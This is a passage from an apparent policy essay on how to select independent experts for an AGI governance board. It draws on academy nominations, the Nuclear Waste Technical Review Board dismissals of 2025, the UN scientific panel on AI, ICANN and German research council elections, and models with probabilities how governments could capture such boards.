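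Closed invitations are faster and can reach people who would never apply on their own, which may matter for secret work. But outsiders can't tell whom the organisers passed over. The US government chose the four physicists of 1945 by invitation, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it set up their panel partly to appease scientists worried about using the bomb. An organiser with that motive has a reason to invite people who will offer reassurance. A board could keep the main benefit of invitations by encouraging particular people to apply and then assessing them alongside everyone else.

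A standing roster is a list of people already judged qualified. The EU keeps a reserve list, for the panel's two-year term, of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat. When the Commission dismisses a member, it takes the replacement from this list or, where necessary, issues a new call. The Future of Life Institute preferred a new call every time, because a list goes out of date and leaves out people who were busy during the first round. The complaint is fair in a field that moves as fast as AI, but a new call takes months, and the EU's first one took almost a year from opening to appointment. Adding new people to the list each year would be better.

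The order of the list matters more. On the example board, seven appointments leave 53 people in reserve. If none of the first seven members is government-aligned, all 12 of the government's candidates are still on the list. A government free to choose from it could then fill every vacancy with one of them. Publishing a ranked list before the first vacancy and following it in order would remove that choice. The EU regulation doesn't require that the list be ranked, or even that the names on it be published.

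### What to publish

The Commission published its criteria in the call, and the regulation requires it to publish the members' names, CVs and declarations. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the appointees are qualified. The regulation does not require the Commission to disclose the number of applicants, their scores or the reasons for its choices, which outsiders would also need to judge whether it chose fairly among qualified people.

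An AGI governance board should publish the criteria and their weights before applications open, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favourite. Afterwards it should publish the number of people who applied and the number who qualified, by country and by field. It should also publish every qualified candidate's score without a name, and mark the scores of those appointed. If the seven members of the example board had the seven highest scores, the government would have had little room to choose at the appointment stage. If they ranked 3rd, 11th, 19th and so on, the government would need to explain why it passed over candidates with higher scores.

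The authority may have good reasons to prefer a candidate with a lower score, such as a shortage of specialists in one field, so the board should publish a short reason each time this happens. The EU has no fixed quota for women or men, but the Commission must prefer the candidate of the under-represented gender when two are equally qualified. Outsiders also need the scores here, because without them they cannot check whether the two candidates were equal.

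Publishing the names of unsuccessful applicants would discourage people from applying, and the public doesn't need them. In a small country, even an anonymous score may identify someone if only two people applied. The board could withhold scores in such cases and still publish the number of qualified applicants. If a guaranteed seat had only one, outsiders could see that the appointing authority had no real choice and ask why there were no others.

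## Nomination by scientific academies

An eligibility rule usually leaves more qualified people than seats, so someone still has to choose among them. One option is a scientific academy, a society of eminent researchers that in most countries elects its own members. The academy draws up a list of candidates, and the government appoints from it.

The academy first asks for suggestions, either from its own members or more widely. An internal committee then compares the candidates, asks the best ones whether they would serve, and decides the final list. Because this committee makes most of the choices, a government with a few allies on it would not need to lobby the rest of the academy, and few outsiders pay attention to the committee. The academy should therefore publish the committee's membership and exclude current government officials from it.

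The government's choice of experts depends mostly on the rules for the academy's list. If the list is binding, the government can appoint only people on it. It can also appoint others when the list is only meant to assist it, as with the list the U.S. Code provides for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

### The list for the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board

The United States created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (NWTRB) in 1987, and the president must choose its 11 members from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The board reviews the Department of Energy's work on storing and disposing of spent nuclear fuel. It reports to Congress and the energy secretary, and can only advise. Its founding law, *42 USC 10262*, required the academy to nominate at least 22 people for the original board and requires at least two nominees for each vacancy. Members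 serve staggered four-year terms, with about half the seats coming up every two years. The president also picks the chair. Members do not need Senate confirmation, according to Exchange Monitor's *Biden appoints slate of new members to Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* (2024).

Nominees must be eminent in a field of science or engineering, and the academy must choose them solely for their record of distinguished service. It may not nominate employees of the Department of Energy, its national laboratories, or its nuclear waste contractors.

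This rule excludes only current employees. In September 2024, the White House published biographies of six people President Biden was appointing. One, Lake Barrett, had run the department's nuclear waste office. Another, Peter Swift, who became chair, had been a senior scientist at Sandia, one of the department's laboratories. Both had worked on Yucca Mountain, the department's abandoned plan for a permanent repository in Nevada. A third, Miles Greiner, had received research funding from the department, according to the University of Nevada, Reno, article *White House appoints Miles Greiner to national board*. These are sensible choices in a small field, but they show that an academy looking for eminent specialists will often find people who have worked for the body under review. A government AGI project would probably employ or fund many of the leading specialists too.

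The law gives a president who dislikes every name on a list no express right to return it and ask for new ones. The president can wait, however, because the law's 90-day deadline for nominations and appointments applied only to the original board. Waiting has a limited effect as long as the existing members want to stay, because a 1995 provision, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code's *section 10262 nuclear waste technical review board*, lets members whose terms have expired serve until their successors take office.

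This rule has mattered in practice. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board Still Waiting for New Members*, apparently from Donald Trump's first term, describes a year in which the administration made no visible effort to fill vacant seats or those with expired terms. A president who delays appointments keeps a predecessor's appointees in office.

### How long the list should be

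Suppose that the names on a list are like random draws from the example board's pool, so that each has a 20% chance of being one of the 12 candidates aligned with the government. The government knows who these candidates are and appoints one whenever it can. The probability that a list of three includes none of them is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the government has a 49% chance of being able to appoint an aligned candidate to each seat. On average, it fills 3.4 of the seven seats this way, and it has a 47% chance of filling at least four, which is a majority.

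| What the academy sends for each seat | Chance that an aligned candidate gets the seat | Average aligned members out of seven | Chance of an aligned majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 20% | 1.4 | 3% |
| Two names | 36% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Three names | 49% | 3.4 | 47% |
| Five names | 67% | 4.7 | 84% |
| Three names, and the government may return the list once | 74% | 5.2 | 92% |

Letting the government choose each member from a list of three gives it a roughly even chance of controlling the board. Letting it return the list is even more damaging, because if the academy has to send three new names, the government in effect chooses from six. Requiring five of seven votes to approve a training run would help, since a government choosing from lists of three would get five members aligned with it only about 21% of the time.

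Sending the names for all the seats in one list also helps the government. The academy's 22 names for the first NWTRB worked out at two per seat, but the president could choose any 11 of them. If the academy sent 14 names for the example board's seven seats, the government could appoint every aligned person on the list, even if separate lists would have put two of them up for the same seat. It would get an average of 2.8 seats, compared with 2.5 from seven separate lists of two, and its chance of a majority would rise from 22% to 29%. With 21 names, the chance would be 68%, compared with 47% from seven separate lists of three.

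The true averages for the longer lists are slightly lower than these figures, because each aligned appointment leaves fewer aligned people in the pool. The assumption of random draws matters more. An academy with good judgment might halve the aligned share of its nominees to 10%, and lists of three would then give the government 1.9 seats. If the government's candidates were unusually keen to serve, or had friends on the committee, the share might double to 40%, and the government would get 5.5. A shorter list is safer in either case, since single names would give the government 0.7 and 2.8 seats respectively.

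Governments will object that a single-name list lets an unelected academy appoint people who can halt a national project. This objection is reasonable, and a government also needs a way to refuse a candidate who, for example, fails a security check. But if a government can refuse one name per seat without giving a reason, it has as much choice as it would with a list of two. Any right of refusal should therefore be limited to a short list of permitted grounds, and the government should have to publish the ground it used, keeping the details secret where necessary.

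Another possibility is to let the government accept or reject the academy's seven names only as a package. This gives politicians a vote on the board as a whole without letting them pick individual members. A random package would contain a majority aligned with the government about 3% of the time, so a single rejection would gain the government very little, and it would have to reject about 30 packages on average before it got such a majority. The method works only when many seats are open at once, because with one open seat the government could refuse individual nominees.

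### The dismissals of 2025

By January 2025 the NWTRB had ten members, all Biden appointees, and one vacancy. On 21 January, the day after Trump returned to office, the White House emailed nine of them and asked them to resign within two days or lose their positions. It spared only Swift, the chair (Camacho and Doyle, 2025, *Trump dismantled the nuclear waste oversight panel. Now what?*). Nuclear Newswire's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* (2025) reproduces the email and includes an account from a member who had refused to resign and had heard nothing more.

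The board continued its work after the deadline passed. Nuclear Newswire's *NWTRB asks DOE, Congress to take action on geologic repository* (2025) reports that in March the board told Congress and the new energy secretary that a permanent repository was essential. Two of the ten members, Barrett and Ronald Ballinger, had left by July, for reasons that are unclear. On 16 July the White House dismissed seven of the remaining eight by email, effective immediately. Camacho's *Trump axes nuclear waste oversight panel* (2025) quotes the board's spokesman, who confirmed that Swift was now the only member and that the board still had its staff and funding.

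Swift attributed the January emails to a wider effort to shrink the government, not to indifference about nuclear waste. He may be right about January, when the administration was cutting widely. The explanation fits July less well, because the White House kept the permanent staff, who probably cost more than seven part-time members. The White House's motive is unclear, but whatever it was, the case shows that a president who had to choose members from an academy's list could still dismiss nearly all of them by email.

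Trump does not appear to have appointed anyone since. The press releases of the NWTRB (2025) record no appointments after Biden's in September 2024, and the newest items on the board's *Latest News* page (2026) are two letters to the Department of Energy from July and August 2026. In *NWTRB hears international waste repository plans* (2026), Exchange Monitor describes the members as academy nominees whom Trump appointed, but it names only Swift, a Biden appointee. The sentence is probably a loose description of the normal procedure. The record of the NWTRB's *Spring 2026 Board Meeting* (2026) is further, weak evidence. It includes comments submitted by a Scott Tyler, which is the name of one of the seven dismissed members, and a sitting member would presumably have spoken from the board's table.

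No one has yet tested whether a president who has just dismissed a board's members will accept the academy's list of replacements.

The one-member board has kept working, though more slowly at first. It postponed its August 2025 public meeting to November and then postponed that one too. In June 2026 it held a meeting on other countries' repositories, and in July it wrote to the department about the lessons. According to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still needs ‘one to two’ repositories for spent nuclear fuel* (2026), the board repeated in its letter that the country needs at least one deep repository and warned against expecting too much from recycling spent fuel. It also criticised the department for concentrating on finding sites and neglecting the organisation it would need afterwards. Swift is evidently still independent of the department, but he is one geoscientist doing work for which Congress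 wanted 11 people from a broad range of disciplines.

Because the list was binding, Trump could dismiss the board's members but could not lawfully replace them with people of his own choosing, so the board was left nearly empty instead of filled with loyalists. For an advisory body, this means less scrutiny. The effect on an AGI governance board would depend on whether a project can proceed without the board's vote. If a training run needs the board's approval and the board needs, say, five members to meet, a government that dismisses the experts also stops its own project. If the project can go ahead unless the board objects, dismissing them removes the board's ability to block it.

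A government could also dismiss members selectively. Even if the academy sends a single name for each seat on the example board, the best arrangement in the table, the chance that at least one of the seven members is aligned is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. If the government could dismiss the rest and the board had no minimum size, the remaining members would always agree with the government. A binding list therefore protects very little unless the law also restricts dismissal.

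### Whether academies are independent

Short lists of nominees shift power from the government to the academy, which helps only if the government doesn't control the academy. A government that controls the academy can use single-name lists to fill all seven seats, because it chooses every name.

The National Academy of Sciences is a private body with a charter from Congress, and it elects its own members. But much of its income comes from contracts with federal agencies, so an administration that disliked its nominations could hurt it by cutting those contracts, without changing its rules. Many academies in other countries have closer ties to their governments.

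The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a public institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, which appoints its president. It employs scientists at more than a hundred research institutes. Its members, many of them outstanding researchers, elect new members, but nominations from its leadership would hardly be independent of the government. If a multinational AGI project let each country's academy nominate experts, China's nominee would in practice be a state nominee.

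The Russian Academy of Sciences lost its independence in stages. A 2013 law merged it with the country's medical and agricultural academies and put its institutes under a new federal agency. In March 2017 the academy called off its presidential election after all the candidates withdrew. Parliament then changed the rules so that the government had to approve candidates before the members voted. The members elected the physicist Alexander Sergeev that September, and President Putin confirmed him. The secret ballot was a real contest, but only among candidates the government had already approved.

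In August 2011, Turkey's government decreed that state bodies would choose most members of the Turkish Academy of Sciences, which had until then chosen all its own members. Dozens of members resigned, and some of them founded a separate Science Academy. An AGI treaty that named the Turkish Academy of Sciences as a nominating body in July 2011 would, by September, have been relying on an institution that had the same name but no longer controlled most of its own membership.

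Hungary is a less clear case. In 2019 parliament transferred the academy's research institutes to a new network with government nominees on its governing board. The academy still elects its own members, so its list of nominees might be independent. But it protested against the transfer and lost, which may make other academies reluctant to nominate someone their government dislikes.

Governments made these changes for reasons unrelated to board nominations. The right to nominate people who can stop an AGI project would make an academy much more worth controlling. A project's founders should therefore check who elects the academy's members, who confirms its president and who funds it, and keep checking after the board exists. The founding law or treaty could also suspend an academy's right to nominate if its government gains the power to choose its members, and could name a substitute in advance.

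### Nominating without the government's help

A hostile government can also obstruct nomination by declining to take part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies on national governments to nominate many of its authors. In 2025, the US government withdrew from preparations for the next assessment and did not collect nominations.

The IPCC's rules also let observer organisations nominate authors, and several American universities already had that status. They formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, and invited researchers to apply through it. The authors the IPCC announced in August 2025 included researchers at American institutions. American climate scientists could therefore take part in the assessment even if their government nominated no one.

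The alliance's nominations worked because the IPCC's own scientific leadership chooses the authors. The US government could refuse to nominate anyone, but it could not reject the alliance's nominees. On a national AGI board whose members the president appoints, a second nominating body would only add names that the president could ignore. A second body would be far more useful in a multinational project, provided that an institution other than the president made the appointments. The project's treaty should then recognise several nominating bodies from the start, because founding one after a government has withdrawn takes time, and the government may contest its right to exist.

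The alliance also did not solve the funding problem. IPCC authors are unpaid, and those from rich countries usually depend on their governments or employers for travel costs. Members of an AGI board would need salaries from the project's protected budget. Otherwise, a government could discourage a nominee by not paying.

### International networks of academies

Any single academy may come under pressure, so the founders could ask a network of academies for nominations. The InterAcademy Partnership links about 150 academies worldwide. Its predecessor for policy work, the InterAcademy Council, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 at the request of the UN and the IPCC, so academies have some experience of organising joint committees on a politically sensitive subject.

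The members of an academy network are national academies, including the Chinese and Russian ones. How much this matters depends on how the network combines their suggestions. Suppose the host government fills each of seven seats from a list of three names, one from each of three academies, and controls one of those academies. That academy can put a candidate aligned with the government on every list, so the government can fill all seven seats with its own candidates even if the other two academies are independent.

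The same government has much less influence if the network sends a single name for each seat. Suppose the three academies draw lots to decide which of them chooses that name. The controlled academy would then supply an average of 2.3 of the seven members. If the other two chose names from the pool at random, they would add about 0.9 aligned members, for a total of 3.3. That is still far too many, so a network should have dozens of academies vote on each name, or bar academies from nominating their own nationals. The ban would also have to cover nationals of allied countries, since two friendly governments could have their academies nominate each other's favourites.

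### Age, speed and AI safety expertise

Critics can fairly say that academies are old and slow, and have too few members who study AI safety. Academies tend to elect researchers for achievements that took decades. Most work on the risks of frontier models is recent, and much of it comes from small non-profit organisations and the laboratories that build the models. Someone who has spent five years finding ways that models deceive their testers may not be a professor or have won any prizes.

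Requiring an established record of distinguished service tends to favor people late in their careers. Of the NWTRB's ten members in January 2025, three were emeritus professors and three were independent consultants with long careers behind them. Such people have an advantage as overseers because they have less to fear from a government that controls grants and jobs. But they could easily lack current technical knowledge of AI, which changes every few months.

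An academy can nominate people from outside its own membership and outside the obvious disciplines. The White House biographies of the six people appointed in 2024 mention several professional fellowships but no membership of the National Academy of Sciences. One of the six, Seth Tuler, studies risk governance and public participation, a specialty most people wouldn't expect on a nuclear waste board. It is less clear that an academy can recognise talent in a young field where its own members disagree about what counts as expertise. The founding law could require the academy to give AI safety researchers a fixed number of seats on its nominating committee, so that they can vouch for work the other members don't know.

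Slowness is a more serious objection. The academies first wrote to Greiner about three years before his appointment. The president presumably took some of that time, and the existing members could stay in office in the meantime, but several generations of frontier models would come out in three years. An academy could avoid most of the delay by keeping a ranked reserve list and sending the top name the same week a seat opened.

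## Search committees that choose the experts

A founding law can also use a search committee instead of the academies. The committee finds and compares candidates, then proposes or appoints them. Its members can come from the fields the board needs, including young ones such as AI safety, and the law can require them to finish by a deadline. Most committees go through six steps.

1. The founders write the mandate, which sets the criteria, the number of seats and the timetable. A government that drafts it can favour its own people by, for example, giving extra weight to experience of classified work.
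2. The committee advertises the seats and approaches people who would not apply unprompted. Members tend to think of people they know, so a committee of officials will probably find a lot of officials.
3. Members score the applications against the criteria.
4. They interview a shortlist. Outsiders can't easily check this step, because a poor impression in an interview can justify rejecting almost anyone.
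5. The committee agrees on a slate, the set of names it puts forward.
6. The appointing authority accepts or refuses the slate. Some committees skip this step and make the appointments themselves.

A few partisan members can do a lot of damage when a committee scores candidates. Suppose two members of a seven-person committee want to help a friend of the government. The other five give this candidate 6 out of 10, and the two give 10. The average rises from 6 to 7.1, which could lift the candidate past dozens of others in a pool of 60, but the median stays at 6. A committee should therefore rank candidates by median score and collect the scores before its members confer.

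The main difficulty is that someone has to choose the committee, as with the national groups at the International Court of Justice. The founders could divide that choice among several appointers, or they could skip the committee and let one official who depends on no single government choose the experts. The United Nations considered both options in 2025, when its member states negotiated how to fill a scientific panel on AI.

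### The appointment committee that the UN dropped

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and has no power to regulate. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on its design.

Developing countries, negotiating as the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 countries, wanted governments closely involved. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (February 2025) proposed a structure like that of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect the panel's leadership, and independent scientists would do the work under them. The IPCC is a respectable model, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments'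 deep involvement in selecting experts.

The ambassadors suggested a selection committee at the end of February. Two weeks later, the G77 replied that it "strongly rejects" the idea, arguing that a committee was unnecessary if states elected the leadership. Rich countries took the opposite position. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries in the talks, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account of his own side's position matches its public statements.

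The first full draft, dated 19 March, proposed a committee for each camp. The UN Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to control the panel's reports, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to them, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks.

The draft of 15 May merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and no longer let the Secretary-General or the Assembly choose its members. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a 20-member Independent Appointment Committee would appoint the panel. A new plenary of the Assembly would elect ten of the committee's members from candidates nominated by states, and the Secretary-General would name the other ten.

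The committee lasted less than three weeks. The 4 June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* replaced it with an open call run by the Secretary-General, who would recommend a "closed list of forty members" for the Assembly to appoint. In their covering letter (United Nations, 2025), the ambassadors attributed the new text to states' edits and to "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement, but did not mention who had asked to remove the committee. The G77 is a likely source of the request because it had opposed the committee. However, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital reported in mid-June that the bloc could not support the new draft either (*Final Stretch, High Stakes*, 2025).

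The Secretary-General gained the most when the appointment committee was replaced. States gained a formal vote on the panel's members, which the May draft had not given them, but they lost ten seats on the committee, which would have compared the candidates. For anyone who wants a particular person on the panel, a yes-or-no vote on 40 names is a poor substitute for those seats. Global Partners Digital, which had welcomed the committee, was therefore only partly right to consider its replacement more state-centric.

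Later changes to the selection clause were small but useful. The draft of 24 June dropped the word "closed", allowed no more than two panel members of the same nationality and excluded UN employees. The ambassadors circulated the last draft on 17 July under a silence procedure, which meant the text would pass unless a state objected before one o'clock the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025).

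The Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), by consensus on 26 August. The final text extends the limit of two to people with the same affiliation and requires the Secretary-General to publish the criteria and give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". The June drafts had promised the same consideration to "other nominations", such as those from universities or civil society, but the final text omits those words. The G77 joined the consensus and recalled that it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes". It had won a privileged mention for state nominees, but no guarantee that any would get a seat.

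### Voting rules for a committee of 20

CADE's summary of the May draft doesn't mention a voting rule for the appointment committee. The rule would have mattered a lot, because states would have chosen exactly half the members.

If the ten state-chosen members voted together, they would need one more vote for a simple majority of 11, or four more for a two-thirds majority of 14. The table also shows the chance of getting the extra votes if each of the other ten members independently has a 20% chance of siding with the states.

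| Rule | Votes needed | Votes needed from the other ten | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 1 | 89% |
| Two thirds | 14 | 4 | 12% |
| Three quarters | 15 | 5 | 3% |

The 20% figure is arbitrary, and a persuasive government could raise it for several members at once. Even so, the gap between the first two rows is large enough that no founder should accept a simple majority on an evenly divided committee.

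At the UN, the ten would rarely have voted as a bloc, since nominees from Brazil, France and China would have disagreed about many candidates. But in a small multinational AGI project led by one country, the host government might have enough influence over its partners to get most of their representatives to support its preferred candidates.

The higher two-thirds threshold still lets any seven members block an appointment, so the ten in the states' half could reject every candidate until the others gave in. The easiest way to end the deadlock would be to divide the seats between the two halves. On the example board, one half would then fill four of the seven seats, and if the government influenced that half, the government would have its majority.

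The founders could prevent this by giving states fewer places. On a committee of 20 with a two-thirds rule, states could hold up to six places without being able to block an appointment, because the other 14 members would have enough votes to approve one. The mandate should also specify what happens if the committee misses its deadline. For example, the candidates with the highest median scores could take the seats automatically, so that a government that prefers an empty board to an independent one would gain nothing from a deadlock.

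### From 2,600 applicants to 40 names

Secretary-General António Guterres ran the UN's open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, which it defined broadly enough to include robotics, agriculture and international law. Candidates for the unpaid post had to fill in a form and send a CV of up to three pages, in English.

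More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one in 65 got a place. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies carried out an independent review of the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO.

These bodies did much of what a search committee does. They were independent of any single government, but not of the UN. Oweke writes that governments also wanted to insulate the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Governments were unwilling, Oweke adds, to give the digital office sole charge of the panel's secretariat. The office nevertheless helped to review the applicants, and the United Nations' *FAQ* says it is to coordinate the secretariat. That role gives the office some reason to prefer experts who will be easy to work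 with, though nothing suggests that this preference influenced its reviews.

Guterres was well placed to resist pressure. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. Guterres was near the end of his second and last term when he drew up the list, so he no longer needed their support. The panel members' terms end in February 2029, and if the panel survives a review in 2027, his successor will have to draw up the next list. A Secretary-General who wants a second term would be more reluctant to pass over a nominee from Washington or Beijing.

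The UN announced the 40 names in early February 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres*). The list has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

The limit on affiliations seems to have mattered too, since two members work at Princeton and two at ETH Zurich. The EU's panel under the AI Act has no such limit. Several members work abroad, including an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon University and a Senegalese scientist at Princeton. A process that relied on government nominations might well have missed them.

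### The vote of February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list reached the Assembly on 12 February. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Russia, China and America's European allies all supported the list.

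The United States objected mainly to the panel itself, which its representative called an overreach of the UN's mandate. But Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* also quotes her concern about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. That concern has some merit. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the three reviewing bodies, but its public accounts of the selection don't include a shortlist, scores or reasons for choosing one candidate over another.

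More disclosure would probably not have changed the American vote, because the administration opposed any UN role in governing AI, but it would have made the complaint much harder to believe.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom its representative described as Russia's nominee. The representative warned of a conflict of interest and, according to the UN's record, said that Neznamov managed a leading state-owned bank. That overstates his position, since the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and as chair of the country's AI ethics commission. Ukraine's concern is still reasonable, because someone who works for a state-owned bank may find it hard to contradict the state.

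Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose Neznamov without also opposing 39 other people, so it abstained. Voting this way also prevented the 193 governments from rejecting individual members they disliked. If the Assembly had voted on each name separately, states could have traded votes as they do in elections to the International Court of Justice, and experts who had criticised a powerful government would have been the obvious targets.

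A project could keep the single vote and still deal with objections like Ukraine's by announcing the slate a month in advance and letting any government or member of the public send the committee evidence against a candidate. The committee would have to answer in writing and could replace the person before the vote. At the UN, only days passed between the announcement and the vote, which left little time to examine 40 people.

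### How many appointees had state backing

The UN has not published how many of the 40 appointees were government nominees. Neznamov is the one clear case, and the evidence is a statement by a hostile government. It is also unclear how much weight "due consideration" carried. It could have broken ties between equally good candidates or put a minister's choice first.

None of the AI panel members' short biographies describes a serving diplomat or ministry official. If officials were as common on the panel as they were on the UN's human rights treaty bodies in 2012, it would have about seven. The open call or the Secretary-General's control of the list may explain the difference, but this evidence is slight and indirect, and the panel's work is also more technical and less attractive to diplomats.

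Other members have looser ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Leslie Teo for AI Singapore, a national programme. Such ties don't show that a government nominated these people or can direct them, since a suitable expert on AI policy will usually have advised a government.

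The UN could show whether state-nominated applicants were more likely to be appointed by releasing the number of applicants and appointees who had a state nomination. Suppose 150 of the 2,600 applicants had government backing, and 20 of the 40 appointees did too. Their success rate would be about 13%, against 0.8% for everyone else. Some of that gap might reflect quality, since governments have reasons to nominate strong candidates, but the UN would have to explain it.

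Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden also think the panel has yet to demonstrate its independence from states. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), they point out that the Secretary-General shortlisted the members and governments appointed them. They say they have no evidence of capture, but they observe that the panel's first report, from July 2026, emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, much like the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Members had elected Yoshua Bengio as one of the panel's two co-chairs in March. If the observation is right, the selection of members shaped the report without any government giving an instruction, and a different 40 members would have ranked the dangers differently.

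### Three committees with longer records

The UN has been through one round of appointments. Three other bodies have used standing committees for longer, and they differ in how much the committee decides.

The **European Research Council**, which awards EU grants for basic research, has a governing body of leading scientists called the Scientific Council. In 2005 the European Commission asked a small committee under Chris Patten, the chancellor of Oxford University, to identify the first 22 members. The committee consulted scientific organisations and proposed names, and the Commission appointed the 22. A standing identification committee now fills vacancies in a similar way.

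The governments of EU member states do not appoint any members under this system. The Commission appoints the identification committee and, on the committee's advice, the scientists, so the system depends on the Commission's restraint. But EU law requires the Commission to agree the identification procedure with the Scientific Council, so it cannot rewrite the procedure alone before a vacancy it cares about. An AGI governance board could have the same right to agree the procedure for choosing its members' successors, provided that the sitting members didn't also choose the successors themselves.

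The Scientific Council resembles an AGI governance board more than most advisory panels do, because it decides how to distribute billions of euros. Governments have not taken over its appointments despite that power. They may have more reason to take over an AGI board's, because refusing a training run could threaten a national strategy, which a grant to a physicist rarely does.

Each EU government nominates candidates for the EU's two courts, the Court of Justice and the General Court. Since 2010, the Article 255 panel, set up under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, has assessed these candidates before the governments jointly decide whom to appoint. Its seven members are former judges of the two courts, judges of national supreme courts and eminent lawyers. The Council of the EU, where the governments sit, appoints the members on the initiative of the president of the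 Court of Justice. The European Parliament proposes one of the seven.

The panel reads each candidate's file and privately interviews those seeking a first term. It assesses legal ability, experience, languages and independence. In its early years it gave a negative opinion on about one in five first-time candidates. Its opinions are not binding, but governments followed every negative one in that period and nominated someone else. Slovakia's second seat on the General Court stayed empty for years, partly because the panel turned down several of the country's candidates.

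Governments probably comply with negative opinions because every member state must agree to an appointment, so a government that wanted to ignore an opinion would have to persuade all the others to ignore it too. If a single state ran an AGI project, its president could overrule an advisory panel without other states' agreement, so the panel's negative opinions would need legal force.

The panel can reject a weak candidate but can't suggest a better one. If it rejected one in five of the 12 government-aligned candidates for the example board, more than nine would remain, still enough to fill all seven seats. The panel also sends its opinions to governments in confidence, so the public learns its general standards but not why a particular person failed. Confidentiality protects candidates' reputations and makes it easier for them to withdraw, but it also protects a government that keeps nominating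 unsuitable people.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, gives its Nominating Committee the most power. The committee chooses eight of the 16 voting members of ICANN's board, and no one has to approve its choices. Its 15 or so voting members come from across the internet community, including individual users, companies that sell domain names, other businesses and the engineers who write technical standards. The group that represents individual users sends five, and no group has a majority.

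ICANN's bylaws limit governments' influence in two ways. The committee that represents governments may send only a non-voting liaison to the Nominating Committee. Also, no national government official, whether elected or employed to shape public policy, may be a voting director. The second rule is well drafted because it excludes a ministry's policy adviser but not a professor at a state university.

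A weakness of ICANN's nominating committee is that companies that sell domain names help choose directors whose decisions affect their income. An AGI project that copied this arrangement might give frontier laboratories votes on the committee that selects their overseers, so it should only let them suggest candidates. ICANN's board also appoints the committee's chair, who has no vote but can influence which candidates get the most attention. It would be better for the committee to elect its own chair.

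### A committee for the example board

The host government should not control enough appointers to reach the committee's voting threshold. Suppose three appointers each choose three members of a nine-person committee, and a candidate needs six votes to join the slate. A government that controls one appointer has three votes, so it needs three more to choose a candidate and one more to block one. If it controls two appointers, it has six votes and can fill all seven seats.

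Having different appointers helps only if they are independent of each other. In a US project, the president, the head of the agency running the project and a Senate leader from the president's party might act as one. A better combination would be a scientific academy, researchers elected by their colleagues, and the leaders of both parties in Congress acting jointly. In a multinational project, the partner governments could jointly fill one third of the places, with at most one going to the host.

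Serving government officials should not serve on the committee or be on its list of candidates. The UN's resolution excludes UN employees but has no equivalent rule for government employees, so a ministry could put forward its own head of AI policy. A rule like ICANN's would stop this, but it should also cover executives of state-owned companies, whom ICANN's definition could miss, and people who left such jobs within about the past two years.

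The committee's slate should have exactly as many names as seats, like an academy's package of names. With ten names for seven seats, the appointing authority could leave out the three most independent people and still call the result the committee's choice. The UN followed this rule, and it worked despite opposition from the country with the most advanced AI industry.

An exact slate gives the committee more power, so it needs to explain its choices. It should publish a short statement of reasons for each person it proposes, its vote on each, and every recommendation it received from a government. The statements would take perhaps a day to write. A member who had pushed through a weak candidate as a favour would have to sign a public explanation of why that person was better than the other 53.

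## Election of experts by their peers

Founders who don't trust anyone to appoint a search committee can let an expert community elect the board's experts. A government that wants its own candidates to win then has to influence hundreds or thousands of voters, who vote in secret and most of whom don't work for it. But the founders must still decide who may vote, who may stand, how votes become seats, whether the result needs a minimum turnout, and who runs the count. A government that controls one of these decisions may not have to persuade many voters.

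### The German Research Foundation's review boards

The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main funder of academic research, has long used such elections. Every four years, researchers elect the members of its review boards, which assess funding applications.

The DFG's *Election Regulations for the Election of the Members of the Review Boards* (2025) require voters in the 2027 election to have a doctorate or a professorship and to be working in research. Most vote through a university or another DFG member. Other institutions qualify only if they have public or non-profit funding and let their researchers publish freely. A similar rule for AI would exclude the staff of frontier laboratories from voting.

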